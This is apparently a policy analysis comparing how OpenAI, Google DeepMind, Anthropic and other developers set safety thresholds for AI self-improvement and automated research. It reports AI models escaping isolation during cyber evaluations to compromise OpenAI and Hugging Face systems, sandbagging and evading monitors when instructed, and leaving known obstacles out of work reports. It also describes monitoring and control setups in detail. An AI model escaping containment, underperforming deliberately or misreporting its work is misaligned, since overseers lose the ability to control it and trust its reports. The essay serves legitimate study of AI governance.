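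Another objection is that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and the public acknowledgment lets outsiders know about the change. But OpenAI itself judges the risk, at a time when it has a strong commercial reason to relax its requirements.

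### How OpenAI has rated its models

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (released on 3 September) were all below that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven most important safety points about the launch, and none concerns self-improvement.

Yet by running time alone, OpenAI's agents already amounted to about three assistants per researcher in mid-August. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had crossed the High threshold, but it does show a mismatch between how OpenAI defines High, by a model's impact on the whole research staff, and how it assigns the rating, one model at a time.

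In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra meets the High threshold but the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model that it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praises the company for admitting the rating but doubts that the accompanying extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

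OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on the tests used to decide whether a model is High for self-improvement and another on additional "informational" assessments. It has separate sections on tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, the card also covers an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". If OpenAI applied one such index consistently to successive models, it could at least roughly measure the rate of progress, which the lagging indicator requires.

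Any rating based on tests also depends on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told the model to underperform on evaluations and evade its monitors, it could do so without detection. OpenAI found no general increase in misbehaviour. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. To account for possible underperformance, the framework allows OpenAI to assume a cautious upper bound on a model's true ability. The lagging indicator is slow but useful here, because a fivefold rise in the company's output would be visible even if the model had hidden its research skills in tests.

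The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This more ordinary fault may matter sooner, because an agent that omits obstacles could mislead engineers who approve training changes based on its own summaries.

### The pause of August 2026

The first test of OpenAI's Critical rules came from cybersecurity. During internal cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Astra, then in development, was not involved.

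On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown the same day and suggested it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework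 to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity and said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model to customers on 3 September, 27 days after it had first raised the possibility of a Critical rating.

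The episode shows that OpenAI will accept delay and expense for a Critical risk. It also shows how flexible "halt further development" can be in practice, since some training continued throughout and the company decided when to resume the rest. *Path to Astra* contains something close to a Critical standard for cybersecurity. Safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from misusing the model, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent for self-improvement, which would also have to address the speed of research. Good containment could make a model with dangerous hacking abilities safe enough to use, but even perfect containment would not slow down research that moves too fast to oversee.

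### New controls on research and internal use

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's cyber skills as its main reasons for the August measures. It said "rapid progress in our internal research" added urgency, but gave no figure or threshold for that progress. The new controls mostly address the cyber concerns. OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and removed shared services that an intruder could exploit. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to cyber-related work because of the possible Critical cyber rating, so a model that was equally good at AI research but worse at hacking would not have triggered them.

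The monitoring rules apply more broadly, covering all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, a substantial amount for a company short of computing power for research.

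Before OpenAI made Astra widely available internally as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted deployment. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to stress that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

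By November OpenAI had made some of these controls faster. On the 9th it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. That doesn't include the time staff need to notice a problem and agree on what it is, which may be much longer.

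The High self-improvement threshold has so far added little to what OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds already required, as the two GPT-6.2 models illustrate. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both. The only specific requirement for High self-improvement is the High standard of security, which already applied to both models because of their cybersecurity ratings. OpenAI may have voluntarily gone further for Astra, as the monitoring and alignment checks that Mowshowitz mentions suggest.

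Many of the cyber controls are still useful for automated research, though none of them measures or limits the rate of progress. Monitoring of training runs could catch an agent that tampers with its successor's scoring rules, and alignment tests before internal use could keep a faulty model from doing research. Both depend on OpenAI being able to read its models, which is getting harder. GPT-6 Astra had more control over its visible reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

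OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. If people had to read and approve the document before each run, the speed of their review would limit the pace of research. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

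OpenAI's plans imply a rough deadline for the revision. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI hopes to have such a researcher by March 2028. If it were better than the best human scientists, it would meet the leading indicator for Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt further development unless it had already specified the missing safeguards.

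## Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has two thresholds for automated AI research. One depends on how far AI has already sped up progress, and the other on what a model can do. Neither includes a figure like OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Among the other large developers, Amazon and Microsoft named automated research as a risk in the safety policies they published in February 2025, while Meta's policy from the same month did not.

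### Two levels without numbers

DeepMind published its first safety policy for advanced models in May 2024. The latest version appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Three of them concern misuse, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. Two concern machine-learning research and development:

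- A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.
- A model reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

DeepMind doesn't define "substantially" and, unlike OpenAI, gives neither a multiple nor a base year. This matters if the speed-up is gradual. Suppose progress gets 30% faster every year. After four years it is nearly three times as fast as at the start, but anyone who takes "historical" to mean last year's pace sees only a 30% increase. The wording also leaves open whether the progress is Google's own or the whole field's.

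In the automation level, "any team" most naturally means whichever team one picks, so a model that could replace only the people who clean training data would not qualify. The level also has a condition about cost, so a model can reach it without being retrained. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year, including its computers, and agents could do the same work for $40 million. The model is below the level, but it would reach it if the price of running it fell to a quarter. DeepMind mainly reassesses new models and new versions, so it could miss a change of this kind.

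### What a model can do and what has already happened

A model reaches the automation level when it is able to do the work the level describes, whether or not anyone has asked it to. The acceleration level depends on how much research has already sped up, so a company can reach either level without the other.

Suppose agents do 60% of every team's work almost instantly and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, research could then move up to 2.5 times as fast. That would surely count as substantial acceleration, but every team would still need its people, so the model would be below the automation level. Conversely, a company short of computing power might have a model capable of replacing any of its teams, but if it can run only a few copies, the pace of research barely changes.

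The main advantage of an ability threshold is that a developer can test for the ability before using the model. An outcome threshold works like OpenAI's lagging indicator. A model can't avoid triggering it by underperforming on tests, but developers can measure the acceleration only after it has happened.

Outcomes also depend on who owns the model. A developer with few chips might see no acceleration from a model that would greatly speed up research at a company with many. If that company obtained the weights, through theft or release, its research would accelerate. An ability threshold is therefore a better guide to how well a developer should guard its weights, but DeepMind uses both an outcome threshold (acceleration) and an ability threshold (automation) for this purpose. It recommends stronger security at the automation level, as though acceleration were milder and came first, which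 seems likely but is not guaranteed.

### The security each level calls for

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 (SL3) on the RAND scale for the acceleration level and SL4 for the automation level, the strictest recommendations in its framework. For all three misuse levels, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. At SL3, DeepMind mentions controls that prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone. At SL4, it adds measures to isolate the weights and strengthen the data centres that hold them. DeepMind follows RAND's goals but not its list of measures, so an outsider could not simply use that list to check whether DeepMind had reached a given level.

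DeepMind recommends only level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with the company's tools and working methods. The weights alone would therefore be less useful to a thief, and stronger security would slow down Google's own researchers. This reasoning has some merit, since a thief would also need data and many chips. But the tools that turn a model into a research agent are also software, and an intruder who reached the weights might well be able to copy them.

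DeepMind can also depart from its recommendations. It may accept weaker security if other developers apply the same to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every leading developer stopped at level 2, each could cite the others to justify it. DeepMind argues that SL4 is effective only if the whole field adopts it, because expensive security at one company achieves little if thieves can take an equally good model from another. That argument is fair for theft, but it doesn't apply to another danger DeepMind lists, a model copying itself out of the company, because Google's own defences would help against that whatever its competitors did.

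### When internal use needs a safety case

DeepMind's safeguards against misuse have to satisfy its reviewers only before it releases a model outside the company. Once a model reaches either of the research levels, DeepMind must also have a safety case before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as automating machine-learning research. The safety case has to show that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. It might draw on how well the safeguards work against a model of that ability, the model's known tendencies and past incidents. Possible safeguards include limiting what the model can access, monitoring it, auditing its work and training it to behave better.

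This is an advantage over OpenAI's entry for self-improvement, which requires only security controls at the High level. But DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's requirement to halt development at the Critical level. It needs no safety case to keep training a model that has reached either research level, as long as it considers the security adequate.

The requirement fits the automation level well but the acceleration level badly. If DeepMind finished a model in January and gave it to its researchers in February, a test in January could show that the model is able to replace a team, and DeepMind would then have to produce a safety case before February. But no test in January could show that people *have used* the model to accelerate progress. If DeepMind found a large speed-up in its records in June, the model would reach the acceleration level four months after the internal deployment that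 the safety case was supposed to precede. The safety case could still govern continued use of that model and the introduction of the next.

DeepMind partly makes up for this with two "alert thresholds", each set slightly below a critical level. When a model crosses one, DeepMind must study how near the model is to the critical level and make a plan. That plan may be to raise the alert threshold, if DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

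The other threshold, new in version 3.1, is a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind must then periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including during high-risk internal use. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This level doesn't require a safety case, but it could matter more in practice than the research levels because a model may be able to evade oversight well before it can replace a research team.

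DeepMind commits to a full assessment of a new model before its first external deployment. A model that Google kept for its own researchers would therefore have no fixed date for a full assessment, although DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate".

The framework is vaguest about who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It leaves this to an "appropriate governance function", but DeepMind doesn't name this body, say who sits on it or explain what happens if it disagrees with the people building the model. The chapter on governance is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this chapter thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement, though it describes the new version as an improvement overall. DeepMind "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities if a model reaches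 a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but this aim doesn't cover a model whose risks DeepMind considers well managed.

### How near the Gemini models are

For the research levels, DeepMind allows itself to treat its own success in speeding up research as evidence of what its models can do, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into machine-learning research than Google does. When it tests for weapons knowledge, by contrast, it has to assume that outsiders might try harder than its own testers to draw that knowledge out. The reasoning is sound, and this evidence is probably more informative than a benchmark, but only Google holds it.

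Earlier assessments relied on tests. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, records that DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model of 2025, on RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR that human experts have also attempted. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the autonomy or uplift levels in the version of the framework then in force.

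Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a "holistic assessment" of the risks from automated research for the company's 2026 flagship model. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and says that some components of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. These findings put Argon below both research levels, since the acceleration level requires a substantial speed-up and the automation level requires that a team could do without its people. The first finding covers only end-to-end acceleration, so there could still be large speed-ups in single steps such as coding.

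The report has separate parts on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not for automated research. OpenAI's reports showed the same pattern for GPT-5.5. The reason in both cases is probably that outsiders can't judge the pace of research without the company's records.

Six weeks later, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a rather different account in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He credited recursive self-improvement with a large part in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems now help DeepMind's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults in successor models. Kavukcuoglu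 was using the term in its loose sense, since he did not claim that this process runs by itself.

The interview and the October report could both be accurate. The four models released in five weeks differ in how they trade speed against depth and may share much of their training, so they don't represent four generations of progress. The report also came before the interview, and the pace may have changed since. But a launch schedule sped up by AI is evidence relevant to the acceleration level, and without a number for "substantially", nobody outside the company can tell how close Google is to it. A published series of measurements using the same method would settle more than either document does.

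The fast schedule also raises the question of which models get a full assessment. A later version of a model needs one only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, with entries up to 5 November, listed only one Gemini 4 model, Argon. DeepMind may have had good grounds for relying on Argon's assessment for other models in the family. But under this rule, a series of modest improvements, each too small to require a full assessment, could add up to a large improvement.

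### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such policies. Not all of them treat automated research as a danger in itself.

Amazon's February 2025 policy had a separate category called "Automated AI R&D". A model would reach its threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon worried mainly that such a model would speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, and less about a loss of human oversight. The company said it would not deploy a model past the threshold without adequate safeguards, but a model can automate research before Amazon deploys it to any customer.

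Microsoft's policy of the same month put AI research under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks independently. Models rated high or critical needed further review and stronger safeguards before deployment. Microsoft also said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, a commitment that in principle covers unreleased models. Both companies set thresholds for model abilities but not for the pace of their own research.

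| Developer and threshold | Trigger | Safeguard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially sped up AI progress | Security level 3 recommended; safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An unnamed internal "governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Model can replace any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 recommended; same safety case | The same body |
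| Amazon (2025 policy) | Model can fully automate frontier AI development | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Company leadership |
| Microsoft (2025 policy) | High or critical rating for autonomy, including AI research | Review and safeguards before deployment; pause if the risk is unmanageable | Company executives |

Meta's February 2025 policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but had no threshold for automated research. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, organises its safety reporting around malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's dangerous capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but not in AI research. Self-improvement would fit naturally under loss of control, but the company's August 2025 policy measured that risk partly by how often a model lied in an honesty test.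 Honesty makes a model a safer research assistant, but the test doesn't measure how much research the model can do.

In China, the clearest treatment of the subject comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, which proposed a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. An accompanying study tested leading models for "uncontrolled" AI research. None crossed even the lower of the study's two warning lines, but those results are now well over a year old. China's commercial developers had published much less at that time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, lists no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1 model, although those dangers are basic to most safety policies. Zhipu AI's chief executive had signed the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval,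 but signing it did not set a threshold inside the company.

### Promises about self-modification

DeepMind has no rule against a system modifying itself without monitoring or human approval. The framework lists monitoring and access limits among the measures that safeguards "may include", and the governance function approves deployments, not individual changes. Kavukcuoglu said in his interview, as Faisal reports, that humans would keep oversight of the process. This statement of intent by a senior executive does not commit Google to any procedure, and nobody could use it to stop a particular change. OpenAI's stated goal of keeping people in the loop is no more binding.

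The omission matters more because of how DeepMind schedules its assessments. An agent that rewrites its own tools and memory can become much more capable while its weights stay the same, and this would not by itself trigger a new assessment because it produces no new version of the model. DeepMind partly allows for this by testing models with the kinds of tools it expects people to add, but it has to guess what those will be before the agent starts building its own.

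## Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic calls for stronger safeguards once automated research doubles the rate of progress. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and more specific than DeepMind's "substantially accelerating". But Anthropic has rewritten it several times. Since February 2026, reaching it has required the company to stop only in circumstances that depend on its competitors.

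The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The current version is 3.4, from July 2026, according to the company's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December 2026.

### From self-copying to research

The first RSP, from September 2023, had no separate threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent was a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would automatically need stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that this threshold was an attempt to have something in place while the company learned more about the threats.

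By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that such a model would not need the stricter safeguards after all. In version 2.0 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which called only for more testing and faster preparation. It also added its first threshold for AI research, covering systems that could significantly advance AI development, mainly because such systems might bring advances faster than it could evaluate them. Anthropic also thought these systems might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

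In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the definitions:

- AI R&D-4 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely.
- AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in method, and expresses both as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold and improvements after the main training run another threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, two years of progress in one would be

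35 × 35 = 1,225,

which Anthropic rounded to about a thousandfold. AI R&D-5 applied if the company observed or projected growth of that size in the world's most capable model, whoever had built it.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to meet its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) security standard, meant to stop non-state attackers such as criminals. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-level attackers, and expected to need another affirmative case. The affirmative case was probably the more useful safeguard at AI R&D-4, since Anthropic said in May 2025 that the danger there came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and security against outside attackers does little to prevent that.

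On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included AI R&D-4.

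The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it for about a year. The new policy also added a threshold for sabotage, which covers models with enough access and autonomy to plausibly tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety. At that threshold, Anthropic promises only to describe the risk and its precautions in its risk reports, and no longer promises to make a case that the risk is acceptable.

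### Version 3.0 and its first correction

Version 3.0 had a single research threshold, essentially the old AI R&D-5. A model would reach it if it could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new version. First, the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had become less interested in safety and more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards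 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Readers then pointed out that the new threshold could refer to AI doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. It also stated that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic described both changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

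But the baseline also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares progress with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", where version 3.0 had used the average for 2018 to 2024. The new comparison comes closer to measuring how much difference the AI makes, which is what Anthropic wants to know. However, outsiders can estimate a historical average from public data, while the new baseline is hypothetical and Anthropic has by far the best information for estimating it.

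### The current test

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. DeepMind's automation level requires a model to replace only one team, but at roughly the same cost as that team.

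The other way to meet the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the baseline rate. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend, if it continued, must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

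Anthropic illustrates the doubling with round numbers. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of the best models then grows

3 × 3 = 9-fold.

Doubling the rate of progress means getting two such years into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81-fold,

and not 18-fold, as one might expect from the word "double".

By the same numbers, doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Suppose it doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, so that they became nine times as efficient in a year. Computing power would still only triple, because it depends on chips and data centres. Effective scale would then grow 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. Algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal pace, for effective scale to grow 81-fold without faster growth in computing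 power. Researchers' productivity might have to more than triple to achieve this, because doubling research output doesn't necessarily double algorithmic progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic made the doubling harder to reach. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The change addresses a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose effective scale has been growing ninefold a year, and investment then slows. Growth would drop to threefold without AI, but AI makes up the difference and keeps it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, and this would count as a doubling under the first comparison alone. Under version 3.4 it doesn't count,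 because growth is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been hard to turn into a working test.

It also tightened the condition about the future. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this "seems likely". The stricter wording suits a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but it is less suited to the worry that progress could outrun testing. If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, Anthropic might reasonably conclude that it had not met the condition, even though its safety staff would have half as long to study each generation of models.

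In one respect, Anthropic's test is more cautious than OpenAI's lagging indicator, which applies only after the speed-up has lasted several months. Anthropic can declare its threshold met on the basis of a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from a securities filing that Anthropic did this in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. The drawback of acting early is that outsiders must judge a forecast, which is harder to check than a record of what has happened.

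### Two lists of safeguards

For each threshold, Anthropic publishes two lists. One covers what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the other covers what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk reliably low. The lists for automated research compare as follows.

| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Ambitious security research; in-house testers who find more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters | A strong argument that even state-backed groups would gain no significant help towards a catastrophe, probably requiring about SL4 |
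| Insiders | Logs of all critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models | A strong argument that even insiders with full access would gain no such help |
| The models' own goals | Systematic alignment assessments | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |
| Outside scrutiny | Risk reports with external review | Ideally, third parties who decide whether a developer's arguments are good enough |

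The most relevant part of Anthropic's own plan is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for security threats, suspicious conduct, and training data or methods that conflict with Claude's "constitution", the public document that describes how the model should behave. In the earlier example of an agent that changes a training recipe and leaves out an awkward experiment, a reviewer might find the missing result in these logs. However, the reviewer would often be another Claude, so the check would work only if that model didn't share the fault it was looking for.

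Anthropic sets target dates for such goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 it had launched its "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to protect the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached its goal for in-house testing on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that looks for ways around the safeguards. This is progress on misuse, but the company measured it using safeguards against biological weapons, which have little to do with whether humans or AI systems do the research. The roadmap's original target for moving towards "eyes on everything" was 1 January 2027, about seven weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

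The threshold also makes external review compulsory in some cases. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models. The reports must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This is a clear improvement on DeepMind's framework, which sets no date for a full assessment of a model used only inside the company.

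Once a model has crossed the research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine any report that Anthropic has "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees the full text except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information.

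However, the published review will usually come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

The industry list is far more demanding. Anthropic would adjust the SL4 standard to the strongest likely attackers outside any credible safety regime, so companies inside one would not have to defend their weights against each other. A developer would also need controls strong enough to stop its most privileged engineers, and even its chief executive, from bypassing an internal policy on how people may use the models. Under Anthropic's own plan, by contrast, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide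 whether the risks are acceptable.

For the third argument, about the models' goals, Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems might be good at deception and might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers treat key evidence as possibly manipulated. This is a higher standard than any company policy discussed so far applies to routine approvals.

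Neither list limits the speed of the research. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the safeguards deal with secondary dangers and miss the main one, a rapid gain in capabilities that leaves people unable to understand or correct the systems they have built. He seems right about the lists. Logs and alignment assessments might show that research was moving too fast to oversee, but Anthropic hasn't said what it would do in that case. Mowshowitz would also like a threshold somewhere between Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling of progress. The policy says that earlier and more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible" but doesn't add any.

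### Why Anthropic will not promise the second list alone

Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while the others went on, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to plan for.

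To support the claim that some safeguards are out of reach, it cites RAND's finding that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But the security level on the industry list is about SL4, so this evidence doesn't quite apply. Karnofsky makes a more direct argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published on the day of the change. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the old upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting use of the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

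An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will go further than its own plan. It covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
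- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and will delay its own work until it does.
- If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

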